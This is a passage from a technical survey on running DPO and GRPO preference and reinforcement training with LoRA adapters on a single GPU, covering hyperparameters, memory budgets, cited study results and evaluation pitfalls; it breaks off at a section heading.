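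The choice of preference pairs can badly damage a model's reasoning. Thakkar and colleagues used DPO with QLoRA to train Mistral 7B, a model without instruction tuning, on the harmlessness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where many of the preferred answers are refusals. The model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 39.5 to 14.9 per cent. When they trained it instead on BeaverTails, whose safe answers are more informative, it scored 40.2 per cent. The instruction-tuned version lost less than one point after training on HH-RLHF, so it is safer to run DPO on a model that can already follow instructions.

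Combining datasets also has risks. Thakkar and colleagues scored the instruction-tuned Mistral on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, where a higher score means less toxicity. The model scored 1.27 before DPO, 3.52 after DPO on harmlessness pairs, and 2.17 after DPO on helpfulness pairs. After DPO on both sets together, it scored −0.03, worse than before DPO. The researchers suggest that the two sets contain conflicting answers to similar prompts.

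Formatting mistakes are less visible. The software must split the prompt from the answer at the right token, because only the answer counts towards the loss. Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025) had to correct this boundary in their data for *Hierarchical Alignment* and left results from the earlier version out of their main comparisons. The recommended practice in TRL is to store the prompt as a separate field, and TRL automatically applies the model's chat format to conversational data.

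TRL's default β is 0.1, and its early documentation suggested 0.1 to 0.5. The current page describes β as both strengthening the preference signal and limiting drift from the reference model. Both descriptions are correct, because a larger β turns a given change in log-probability into a larger margin, so the loss flattens out sooner and pushes the model less to keep changing. The loss on a pair falls to 0.2 when the margin reaches about 1.5. That takes a gap of 3 between the two responses' changes in log-probability at β = 0.5, 15 at 0.1, and 150 at 0.01.

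The Zephyr page doesn't list β, but its other figures are enough to calculate it. Between step 100 and the end of the run, the preferred answers' average reward fell by 0.906 while their log-probability fell by 90.6. The ratio of these changes gives a β of 0.01, a tenth of TRL's default, which allowed the model to drift far from the reference model.

TRL's default learning rate for DPO is 10⁻⁶, and its documentation recommends about 10⁻⁵ for adapters. The table shows that learning rates in published LoRA runs vary by a factor of ten. It includes *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared several preference methods on the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B.

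| Run | Model size | Learning rate | Pairs per update | Pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Zephyr | 7B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 | about 61,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | 3B to 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 10,000 |
| Thakkar and colleagues | 7B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 11,200 |
| Yao and colleagues | 7B and 8B | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 10,000 |

These rates are all well below those for SFT. Thakkar and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁴ for SFT, four times their rate for DPO. Starting at 10⁻⁵ is reasonable. If the preferred answers lose probability quickly, the learning rate is one of the first settings to lower.

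**Length limits.** TRL's limit of 1,024 tokens covers the prompt and answer together, and the trainer cuts off the rest. If a long answer goes wrong only after the cutoff, the model never trains on the part that explains the preference. If the prompt alone exceeds the limit, both answers are cut entirely, so the margin stays at zero and the pair contributes nothing to training. Early versions of TRL shortened the prompt first and the answers only if necessary, so the same script can train on different text under different versions. Chen and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for the prompt and 2,048 in total. It's worth counting how many pairs exceed the limit before training, since raising it uses more memory for both answers.

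### How failure shows

The Zephyr page records an evaluation every 100 steps. The last two columns below show the average rewards divided by β, which gives the change in log-probability from the reference model.

| Step | Evaluation loss | Reward accuracy | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.679 | 69.9% | +5 | +1 |
| 300 | 0.593 | 71.9% | −44 | −85 |
| 600 | 0.558 | 75.8% | −70 | −128 |
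| End | 0.547 | 74.2% | −86 | −153 |

The small changes at step 100 are expected with the right reference model. After that, the preferred answers became less likely for most of the run, and the loss improved only because the probability of the rejected answers fell further. If the fall of 86 in log-probability were spread evenly over an answer of 300 tokens, each token would be about 25 per cent less likely than before. Hugging Face describes this pattern as normal for DPO, which usually works more by suppressing rejected answers than by promoting preferred ones.

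The lost probability moves to other outputs, and the DPO loss does not restrict which ones. They may be better answers than either one in the pair, or text that nobody has judged. A moderate fall therefore doesn't prove that training has failed, but a steep one is a reason to read the model's new outputs. If they have got worse, the user can raise β, lower the learning rate or add an SFT term to the loss, which directly trains the model to produce the preferred answer. TRL can combine the two losses with weights the user chooses.

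Reward accuracy adds little information here. It had reached 69.9 per cent by step 100, when the loss had hardly moved, and it gained only about four points while the log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 91. Even that gain is uncertain, because every accuracy on the page is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each was measured on only about 256 pairs. The difference between 75.8 and 74.2 per cent would then be four pairs.

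Growing answer length is another warning sign. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a small change to each token adds up to more in a long answer. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 5 to the total for a 500-token answer but only 1 for a 100-token answer. If the preferred answers in a dataset tend to be longer, the model can reduce its loss partly by favouring length. To address this, TRL has one option that divides each log-probability by the number of tokens and another that gives less weight to the part of the longer answer beyond the length of the shorter one. DPO doesn't generate answers during training, so the standard training log doesn't include their length. To measure it, the user has to generate answers to a fixed set of prompts before and after training and compare their lengths.

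The most misleading outcome is a run that improves preference scores but not the model's writing. One cause is that reward accuracy measures change relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference gives the rejected answer a log-probability 10 higher than the preferred one, and training narrows the gap to 2. At β = 0.1 the margin is 0.8, so the pair counts as correct, but the model is still about seven times as likely to write the rejected answer. The pair's gradient weight has also dropped from 0.5 to 0.31. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this "premature satisfaction" and treats it as a basic weakness of measuring progress against a reference.

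Yao and colleagues found a gap of this kind between preference scores and writing quality. They trained the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. The trained model beat the original model in 87.6 per cent of comparisons on a test based on log-probabilities. But its score fell from 7.41 to 7.23 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o marks written answers out of 10. DPO did worse on MT-Bench, at 7.08, and lost 1.75 points on the mathematics questions, though it improved by 2.2 percentage points on a test of following precise instructions. Yao and colleagues were promoting their own method and gave every method the same learning rate, five times what TRL recommends for DPO with adapters. With better tuning, DPO's scores might not have fallen.

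Chen and colleagues found that even the DPO loss on held-out pairs can be misleading about which model gives better answers. They put adapters either on the middle third of the layers or on all layers, with the same number of trainable parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, adapters on the middle layers gave a slightly lower loss, but two AI judges preferred the answers from the model with adapters on all layers. The differences in such comparisons are often small. When three people compared two other Llama adapters on 120 prompts, one won 158 judgements and the other 133, with 69 ties, which is consistent with no difference.

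A usable check therefore has to include answers the model generates for prompts that weren't in the training data. Chen and colleagues gave the AI judges each pair of answers in both orders, because judges can favour whichever comes first. They also counted empty and cut-off answers instead of dropping them, which matters for DPO because a damaged model may produce many of both.

### How close LoRA comes to full-parameter training

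Thakkar and colleagues provide the most systematic early evidence on preference training with adapters. They ran more than 300 experiments on four 7-billion-parameter models, using SFT and DPO, with five random seeds per experiment. Every experiment used LoRA or QLoRA, so the study can compare those two methods with each other but not with full-parameter training.

They concluded that LoRA and QLoRA perform similarly. Their results support this for multiple-choice knowledge questions but not for written answers. On the multiple-choice questions, the two methods differ by at most 1.4 percentage points after DPO on BeaverTails, and QLoRA never scores lower. For written answers, the table shows how often the two instruction-tuned models' answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions.

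| Model and training pairs | QLoRA | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, harmlessness | 13.0% | 13.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, helpfulness | 15.3% | 19.0% |
| Vicuna 7B, harmlessness | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Vicuna 7B, helpfulness | 11.9% | 20.4% |

LoRA does better in every row, and for Vicuna trained on helpfulness the gap is too large for the choice of 805 questions to explain, so it is hard to call these results similar. The models are also old. Vicuna derives from the first Llama, and a current model might give different results.

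Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, did include full-parameter training. They used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and the task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The model reached these accuracies on about 40,000 development examples:

| | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
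|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter training | 89.87% | 90.05% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 87.70% | 88.48% |

LoRA was 2.17 percentage points behind after SFT and 1.57 points behind after DPO. Because the gap narrowed during the DPO stage, the experiment gives no reason to think that LoRA is especially bad at DPO. The figures come from single runs, so the variation between runs is unknown. LoRA may also be capable of better results. In a shorter test, rank 16 did worse than ranks 4 and 8, which Feng and Yang attribute to the optimization rather than a limit of the adapter.

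The task is a bigger obstacle to applying this result to chat models. Each "answer" was one of two labels, with the correct label as the preferred answer and the wrong one as the rejected answer. The DPO loss Feng and Yang give also has no reference model. With only two labels, that loss trains an ordinary yes-or-no classifier, and Feng and Yang note that it closely resembles the supervised objective. A chat model chooses among countless possible answers, each hundreds of tokens long, and DPO may lower the probability of both answers in a pair, which cannot happen when there are only two labels and lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other.

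They also tried DPO on continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, which is closer to ordinary text generation. The best gain over SFT was 0.28 points on a measure of overlap with the original text, about as much as the score varied between random seeds. Using five rejected continuations per prompt instead of one raised the number of pairs from 65 to 325 but removed the gain, so extra pairs for the same prompts may be a poor substitute for new prompts.

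More recent and relevant experiments on 7-billion-parameter chat models, by Chen and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues, compare adapters with each other rather than with full-parameter training. Chen and colleagues did find that LoRA with DPO improved on the starting model at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The Thinking Machines Lab study compared LoRA with full-parameter training but did not test DPO.

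A convincing comparison would start both methods from the same SFT model, train them on the same pairs, tune the learning rate separately for each, and repeat the runs with several seeds. It would then compare the models' written answers, since loss and reward accuracy can be misleading. Full-parameter training of a 7-billion-parameter model needs more memory than most single GPUs have, so most people who rely on single-GPU DPO can't run that comparison.

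## Running reinforcement learning with GRPO on one card

GRPO, unlike DPO, requires the card to generate answers as well as train on them, and the main difficulty is fitting both processes into the same memory.

### From eight answers to one update

At each step, the software samples a group of answers to each prompt and records the probability that the model gave to every token it chose. The reward function scores the answers, and GRPO turns each score into an advantage:

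advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Some code uses the sample standard deviation instead, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.

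| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, write out the objective that training maximises. For one answer it is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD.

A is the advantage, and ρ is the current probability divided by the recorded one. In practice, the software applies the formula to each token. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives 0.2 as a typical ε. If the probability of a token in a correct answer has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, its ρ is 1.3, but the objective uses only 1.2, so raising the probability further doesn't increase the objective. This limits how far one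 batch of answers can move the model. If the software makes only one update per batch, ρ is still 1 when it computes the gradient, so the clip has no effect.

D measures drift from the reference model, and β sets its weight. If q is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's, then D = q − log q − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. As in DPO, the reference model is the current model with its adapter switched off. The backward pass then updates the adapter, and the updated model generates the next group of answers.

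As the last row of the table shows, a group whose answers all score the same gives the model nothing to learn from. This happens most often when the prompt is very easy or very hard for the model. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the answers in a group of eight are all right or all wrong with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is less than 1 per cent at p = 0.5 and 10 per cent at p = 0.25, but 66 per cent at p = 0.95 and 85 per cent at p = 0.02. Useful prompts are therefore ones that the model gets right some of the time. Smaller groups waste more of these prompts. At p = 0.25, the answers in a group of four all score the same 32 per cent of the time.

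For this reason, a run can appear to have failed when it is working. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and saw a reward and loss of exactly zero in about 70 per cent of steps. He nearly cancelled the run, but the average reward in the remaining steps was 0.48 and the model was improving.

### What dropping the critic saves

PPO's critic is usually about as large as the model being trained. With full-parameter training, a critic the size of Llama 3.1 8B would need another 128 GB of memory. GRPO replaces the critic with a group average, which takes up almost no memory.

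Omitting the critic saves less memory with LoRA, because a critic could use the same frozen weights with its own adapter. It would still need separate forward and backward passes, and its mistakes would distort the updates. A critic has to estimate how hard each prompt is, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, which cancels out the difficulty. However, GRPO requires more generation because it needs several answers to every prompt.

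### Why generation takes most of the time

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the card must read all the weights from its memory. For Llama 3.1 8B in 16 bits, that is 16 GB. An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB per second, so each token takes at least 16 milliseconds and an answer of 4,096 tokens takes more than a minute. Generating eight answers together is much more efficient than generating them in turn, because each reading of the weights produces a token for all eight. Training on an answer is faster than generating it because the tokens already exist, so the card can process them in parallel.

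Unsloth's 2025 guide *Reasoning* reports that a 4-bit, 3-billion-parameter Llama model generates about 4,000 tokens a second on a 40 GB A100 and 300 on a T4. At those speeds, eight answers of 4,096 tokens each would take 8 seconds on the A100 and 109 seconds on the T4. Over 300 steps with one prompt each, generation alone would take 41 minutes on the A100 and about nine hours on the T4.

Generation also needs memory of its own. To write the next token, the model has to consult every earlier one. The software avoids recomputing them by storing two vectors, called the key and the value, for each token in every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, each vector contains 1,024 numbers, so this KV cache takes up

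2 vectors × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes × 32 layers = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token.

An answer of 4,096 tokens takes up 512 MiB of cache, so a group of eight takes up 4 GiB, about three quarters of the size of the model in 4 bits. Doubling either the answer length or the group size doubles the cache.

### How Unsloth fits both jobs on one card

The simplest design runs vLLM and the trainer as separate programs, each with its own copy of the model. In Unsloth's example, each program gets half of an 80 GB card. The weights take up 16 GB of each half, which leaves vLLM 24 GB for its cache and the trainer 24 GB for activations, gradients and the optimizer.

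Unsloth makes vLLM and the trainer share one copy of the model weights, which frees 16 GB. LoRA works well here because the shared weights never change, so only the small adapter has to be sent to vLLM after each update. Verma warns that if this transfer fails, vLLM silently keeps generating with the old adapter, and the recorded probabilities no longer come from the model being trained.

Generation and training alternate, so the cache and the training data also don't need memory at the same time. vLLM has a sleep mode that frees the cache, but it also takes the weights off the card while the trainer is still using them. Unsloth therefore wrote its own version, called Standby, which deletes only the cache. In the 80 GB example, generation and training can then take turns using the same 64 GB. Unsloth tested this on a T4 with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and two answers per prompt. Without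 Standby, training ran out of memory when vLLM had 80 per cent of the card's memory. With Standby, vLLM could have 95 per cent, and the run completed 40 steps in 40 minutes.

The logits are the other large use of memory. For eight answers of 4,096 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, the full table of logits in 32 bits would take up 16.8 GB. The update needs only the probability of the chosen token at each position, so the software can work through the table in pieces, as it can in SFT. Unsloth's *Reinforcement Learning GRPO with 7x Longer Context* describes splitting the table by answer and then each answer into at least four chunks. For four answers of 8,192 tokens, Unsloth says this reduces the logits from 3.3 GB to 0.207 GB. Its formula leaves out the number of bytes per logit. At the 32 bits that Unsloth uses, the figures should be about 15.6 GiB and 1 GiB, which is still a sixteenfold reduction.

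Unsloth states these limits for single cards:

| Card | Model and method | Context length in tokens | Answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 GB | gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model | 20,000 | not stated |
| 24 GB | Qwen3-VL-8B, QLoRA | 32,000 | not stated |
| A100, 40 GB | Qwen2.5 3B, 16-bit LoRA | 10,000 | 8 |
| H100, 80 GB | Llama 3.1 8B, QLoRA | 47,500 | 2 |
| H100, 80 GB | Qwen3-8B, QLoRA | 110,000 | not stated |
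| H100, 80 GB | Qwen2.5 14B | 32,768 | 8 |
| H100, 80 GB | Qwen3-32B, 16-bit LoRA | 6,144 | 2 |
| B200, 192 GB | gpt-oss, QLoRA | 380,000 | not stated |

These are the developer's own claims, from different versions of its software. Two answers is the smallest group GRPO can use, but it is a poor choice for real training because, at p = 0.25, 62.5 per cent of such groups would be unanimous. Generating all the answers in a group of eight at once, at 47,500 tokens, would also need 46 GiB of cache.

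In Unsloth's best-known comparison, training Llama 3.1 8B with eight answers of 20,000 tokens takes 54.3 GB with Unsloth and 510.8 GB without it. This comparison has a similar weakness, because both totals include the cache for only one answer. With all eight in the cache, Unsloth's total would be about 72 GB.

Outside evidence confirms that ordinary GRPO runs fit on consumer cards. *Composition Collapse* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one RTX 4090, using Unsloth's version of TRL and eight answers per prompt. The runs used only 120 to 300 prompts and took one to five hours. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) used 4-bit weights, LoRA and four answers per prompt on one RTX 5090, though the model that judged the answers ran remotely. A later section covers how generating from 4-bit weights affects quality and speed.

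### Tina and the nine-dollar model

In Tina, Wang and colleagues tested how cheaply GRPO with LoRA could improve a model's reasoning. They added a rank-32 adapter to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning, then sampled four answers per prompt, each limited to 3,584 tokens. The best run used 7,000 problems and a reward that weighted correctness twice as heavily as format. It ran on two 48 GB L40S cards, each handling both generation and training. Tina is therefore strong evidence that GRPO can improve reasoning on a small budget, but it isn't strictly a single-card result.

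The best checkpoint (a saved copy of the adapter from partway through training) averaged 50.60 per cent on six mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 41.18 for the starting model and 41.60 for a model that others had trained on the same problems with full-parameter reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, Tina's score rose from 23.3 to 43.3 per cent, or from 7 correct answers to 13.

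Wang and colleagues put the cost at $9, of which $8 went to training up to that checkpoint, step 450, and $1 to evaluating it. But nobody could have known in advance that step 450 would be the best. Training for the full epoch and evaluating all 17 checkpoints cost $31, and all the experiments in the paper cost $526. These figures exclude the cost of DeepSeek's work on the starting model, which could already reason at length.

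The score also overstates the improvement, because Wang and colleagues chose the checkpoint using the same benchmarks on which they reported it. The next checkpoint, 50 steps later, averaged 43.05 per cent and solved 6 of the 30 AIME problems, one fewer than the starting model. The mean across all 17 checkpoints is 46.0 per cent, so a gain of about 5 points is a fairer estimate than 9, and even that relies on a single evaluation of the starting model. Most of the gain came in the first 50 steps, by the end of which the average had reached 47.72 per cent.

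In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained five models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on a single 48 GB A40, with eight answers per prompt. Each run took up to 24 hours and cost about 7.20 dollars. The clear success was DeepScaleR, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9 to 40.0 per cent.

That gain may be mostly due to how the model was measured. Wang and colleagues had tested the same untrained DeepScaleR and scored it at 36.7 per cent on AIME 2024. Their scores on two other competitions were also within two points of those Khan and colleagues reported after training. DeepScaleR's answers averaged about 3,150 tokens at the start, close to the 3,584-token limit, and Khan and colleagues suggest that it learned to be more concise. Part of the improvement could come from finishing more answers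 within the limit.

Two general-purpose models improved on an easier mathematics test during training, but their final competition scores were nearly identical to their starting scores. Sampling alone would normally cause more variation, so the final evaluation may have run without the adapters. The remaining two models, both already specialised in mathematics or reasoning, stalled at low rank and got worse at high rank. Khan and colleagues argue that low-compute, noisy updates damage models that are already near their best. DeepScaleR doesn't fit this account, because it was just as specialised and improved the most.

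### Writing the reward

Most GRPO rewards combine a term for a correct answer with smaller terms for its format. *Composition Collapse* gave 1 point for a correct result and 0.1 each for an opening and a closing tag, and subtracted 0.2 for copying the template from the prompt. Khan and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct final answer and 0.2 for the right format.

Extracting the answer from the model's text often causes errors. A rule that takes the last number will sometimes pick up an intermediate result, and a rule that compares text exactly will mark 1/2 wrong when the key has 0.5. Verma recommends having the model put its final answer in a marked box, scoring a missing box as a failure, and comparing answers by value. In one of his evaluations, a 512-token limit cut off the model before it reached its answer, and a fallback rule scored whatever number it found. With both corrected,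 the trained model scored 90.5 per cent and the untrained one 89.5, a difference of two questions out of 200.

A small format bonus can have a much larger effect than its weight suggests. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but two have the right format and score 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus, so those two answers get advantages of +1.73 and the others −0.58, exactly as if the two had been correct. On problems that the model can't yet solve, it therefore learns only the format. Verma describes this outcome, with the format reward at its maximum and accuracy at zero. Rewarding format only when the answer is correct prevents this, but groups with no correct answers then provide no training signal. A short round of SFT on well-formatted answers can teach the format before GRPO begins.

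Partial credit gives wrong answers different scores, so fewer groups have identical scores throughout, but it can also reward the wrong thing. Verma trained a search agent using word overlap as the reward. The overlap score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

### Signs that a run is failing

The average reward doesn't show whether a run has finished learning or never started. Verma also logs the share of groups in which all answers were right and the share in which all were wrong.

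If every answer is correct in most groups, the model is near its ceiling on that data. Verma trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 81.7 to 94.62 per cent in the first 100 steps, but only to 94.85 per cent after 250, a gain of three correct answers on a test of 1,319 questions. Training on harder problems would have been a better use of the card.

If every answer in most groups is wrong, the problems may be too hard, and training for longer won't help. One of Verma's runs stayed at zero reward for all 156 steps. The token limit can also be too low. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 256-token limit cut off every answer, so none could score. Raising the limit to 1,024 reduced the share cut off to about 3 per cent, and training began to work.

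Growing answer length is harder to interpret, because a model may need more steps to solve harder problems, but it is a bad sign if accuracy doesn't rise too. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token in a wrong 2,000-token answer gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong 500-token answer, which encourages long wrong answers. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this averaging and also the division by the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues found that it reached about the same best score as GRPO in less than a third of the training steps, but their scores vary so much between checkpoints that this is weak evidence that it learns faster.

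A flat reward may also mean that the run is too short. Unsloth advises at least 300 steps, 500 prompts if possible, and around 12 hours for decent results. But on a larger dataset, Tina's average fell from 48.4 per cent at step 1,000 to 34.5 at step 2,500, well below the starting model. This contradicts the Unsloth guide's claim that more training is always better. It is safer to save checkpoints and choose among them using problems outside the final test.

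### Telling a skill from a format

A model can score higher after GRPO without solving more problems, because training may only have taught it to put answers in the format the scoring program recognizes. Lyu (2026) measured this effect in *Same Answer, New Box* by giving multiple-choice questions from other subjects to published 7-billion-parameter models from before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. He scored the same outputs twice, first with answer-finding code from public repositories and then with his own program, which accepts answers in a box or in ordinary text.

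The average gain was 22.5 points when scored with the public code but 4.0 with Lyu's program, so 82 per cent of the gain came from format. The untrained models usually stated their answers in a sentence, while the trained ones more often put them in a box. When other language models graded a sample of the outputs instead, the share due to format was 77 per cent.

The share of the gain that comes from format depends on the model and the scoring code. For one 32-billion-parameter pair, it was only about 2 per cent. It was also lower when the code looked for answers in the text as well as in a box. These models had full-parameter training, so the share could be different for LoRA. Wang and colleagues suspect that format is a large part of what LoRA learns so quickly in Tina, but they didn't rescore their outputs to test this.

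Rescoring takes the least compute of these checks, because it needs no further training and runs on a laptop. A stronger check is to train a second adapter with a reward for format alone and see how much of the gain remains. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) found that the model learned mainly format in the first 15 steps, whether it was rewarded for correct answers or only for format. But in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), format explained only some of the improvement. Even with a single training problem, rewarding correct answers beat rewarding format by 7.4 points on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

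Training with random rewards is another useful control. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but barely improved Llama 3.1 8B's score or lowered it. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from something Qwen already had, and the paper points to memorised test problems. A higher score from a Qwen model on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it learned a new skill.

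The most direct test uses problems that are harder than those in training. In three of its four GRPO runs, *Composition Collapse* trained on problems with up to six linked steps and tested on problems with eight. A model that has learned only where to put its answer does no better than the untrained model on the longer problems, provided both get the same formatting instructions and the scoring program can read both models' answers.

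## Choosing LoRA settings and measuring the gap to full-parameter training

People who can't run full-parameter training have to rely on comparisons by groups with more hardware to learn how much quality LoRA loses. Those comparisons disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from how each group chose its settings, especially the learning rate.

### The evidence for parity

In the most thorough comparison, *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) compared full-parameter training with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They tried a range of learning rates in every condition. A rate that works well for one method can be far off for the other, so a comparison at a single rate may only show which method that rate suits.

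For SFT, the lab made one pass through Tulu 3, a set of instructions with answers, and part of OpenThoughts3, a set of worked reasoning examples. High-rank adapters and full-parameter training followed almost the same curve. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. The lab attributes this to the adapter running out of capacity, after which it keeps learning but improves less with each step. The lab compared losses rather than written answers, which gives cleaner curves but misses any difference in quality that doesn't show up in the loss.

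For reinforcement learning, the lab trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, using a simple algorithm similar to GRPO. Within the noise of the results, adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full-parameter training even at rank 1, and they worked over a wider range of learning rates. The lab chose Llama because Qwen's pre-training data included material that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. In a larger experiment, the lab did train a Qwen model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base, on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 harder problems. Adapters of several ranks and full-parameter training again progressed almost identically, including on AIME problems outside the training data.

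Parity depended on three settings.

**Layers.** Hu and colleagues originally put adapters only on the attention matrices, which let tokens draw on one another, and many later projects did the same. Thinking Machines Lab found this clearly worse than adapting the MLP matrices, which process each token separately and contain most of a model's weights. The MLP adapters did better even with a similar number of trained parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-128 adapter on the MLP (0.24 billion parameters) outperformed a rank-256 adapter on attention (0.25 billion). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters didn't improve results further, but putting adapters on every matrix is a safe default.

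**Batch size.** On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA fell further behind full-parameter training as the batch grew, and a higher rank didn't help. At a batch size of 32, the gap was smaller and shrank during training. The lab suspects that the product BA is harder to optimize than a single matrix. The larger gap at big batch sizes matters little in practice, because both methods reached their best loss with small batches, which also fit on a single card.

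**Learning rate.** The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full-parameter training, with a fitted ratio of 9.8 across 14 Llama and Qwen models. It changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512, partly because LoRA's formula divides BA by r. BA is a sum of r rank-one matrices, so dividing by r turns the sum into an average and keeps the expected size of the first update the same at every rank.

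Nobody has explained the factor of ten. The lab's own attempt gives a ratio of the model's width divided by 2α, which is 4,096/64 = 64 for Llama 3.1 8B at α = 32. The ratio also seems to depend on the length of the run. B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown, and learning speeds up during training. The lab estimates that runs of under about 100 steps do best at around 15 times the learning rate for full-parameter training, though it calls the evidence preliminary.

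### Who has checked it

Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in this result. In the same week that it published the study, it announced its first product, Tinker, a paid service for LoRA training. Kellogg (2025), in *ThinkyMachines*, remarks that the study gave LoRA training legitimacy just before the launch. The conflict of interest makes outside replication more important, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

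Hugging Face repeated the reinforcement-learning result with TRL. It trained its own 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 on mathematics problems for 500 steps, using a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for a rank-1 adapter and 10⁻⁶ for full-parameter training. The reward curves matched, and LoRA used much less memory. Hugging Face assumed the tenfold ratio instead of testing other learning rates, and it reports only the reward during training, not scores on new problems. It also says the lab behind the original study recommends batches smaller than 32, but the study sets no such limit.

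mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* covers both SFT and reinforcement learning on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. LoRA matched full-parameter training on small datasets, including an SFT set of 6,400 examples, and its best learning rate was again about ten times higher. One detail differs from the original, because lower ranks in SFT preferred lower learning rates. The lab had seen this clearly only at rank 1.

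Baseten (2025), another company that sells AI infrastructure, tested when small adapters lack the capacity to match full-parameter training. It trained models to write clinical notes, with about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per example. At 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind, while rank 8 and above still matched full-parameter training.

### How much an adapter can hold

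The lab tries to predict such limits by comparing the amount of information in the training data with the amount the adapter can store. It cites earlier research that found neural networks can store about two bits per parameter. A rank-16 adapter on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 41.9 million parameters, so it can store about 84 million bits. Memorising typical training text exactly takes around one bit per token, so the adapter could memorise about 84 million tokens of answers. A rank-256 adapter could memorise about 1.4 billion.

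Baseten's result fits this estimate closely. Its 30,000 notes contain about 30 million tokens of output, or 30 million bits at one bit per token. On a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-4 adapter has room for 21 million bits and a rank-8 adapter for 42 million, so the estimate puts the limit between the two ranks, where Baseten found it. The closeness is partly luck. A clinical note repeats much of its input, so it should carry less than one bit per token, and a model can learn to write good notes without memorising any. The estimate is useful as a rough upper limit on the capacity the adapter needs.

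Reinforcement learning needs much less adapter capacity. The lab counts each reward as one bit because it indicates only whether an answer was right. Its MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the model could learn at most 320,000 bits from the rewards. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 2.6 million parameters. At two bits per parameter, it can store about 16 times that maximum.

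One bit per answer is usually an overestimate, because a right-or-wrong result carries a full bit only if both outcomes are equally likely. If the model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, each result carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 2 per cent it carries 0.14. A graded reward with eight levels can carry up to three bits, but even that would raise the total in the MATH run only to 960,000 bits, which still fits in a rank-1 adapter.

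The assumption fails for methods that give feedback on every token. In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) have a model critique its own finished attempt, then score each token of the attempt by the probability the model assigns it after reading the critique. At one bit per token, 320,000 answers of 4,096 tokens would carry 1.3 billion bits, about 250 times the capacity of a rank-1 adapter. The argument for tiny adapters therefore applies to GRPO with one score per answer, but not to every method that trains on a model's own answers.

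The lab's derivation only puts an upper limit on how much training can reveal about the reward function. It doesn't show that a low-rank matrix can express the change in behaviour needed to increase the reward, or that the optimizer will find that change. The derivation gives a good reason to expect that rank 1 will have enough capacity, but a run can still fail for other reasons.

### A study that puts LoRA behind

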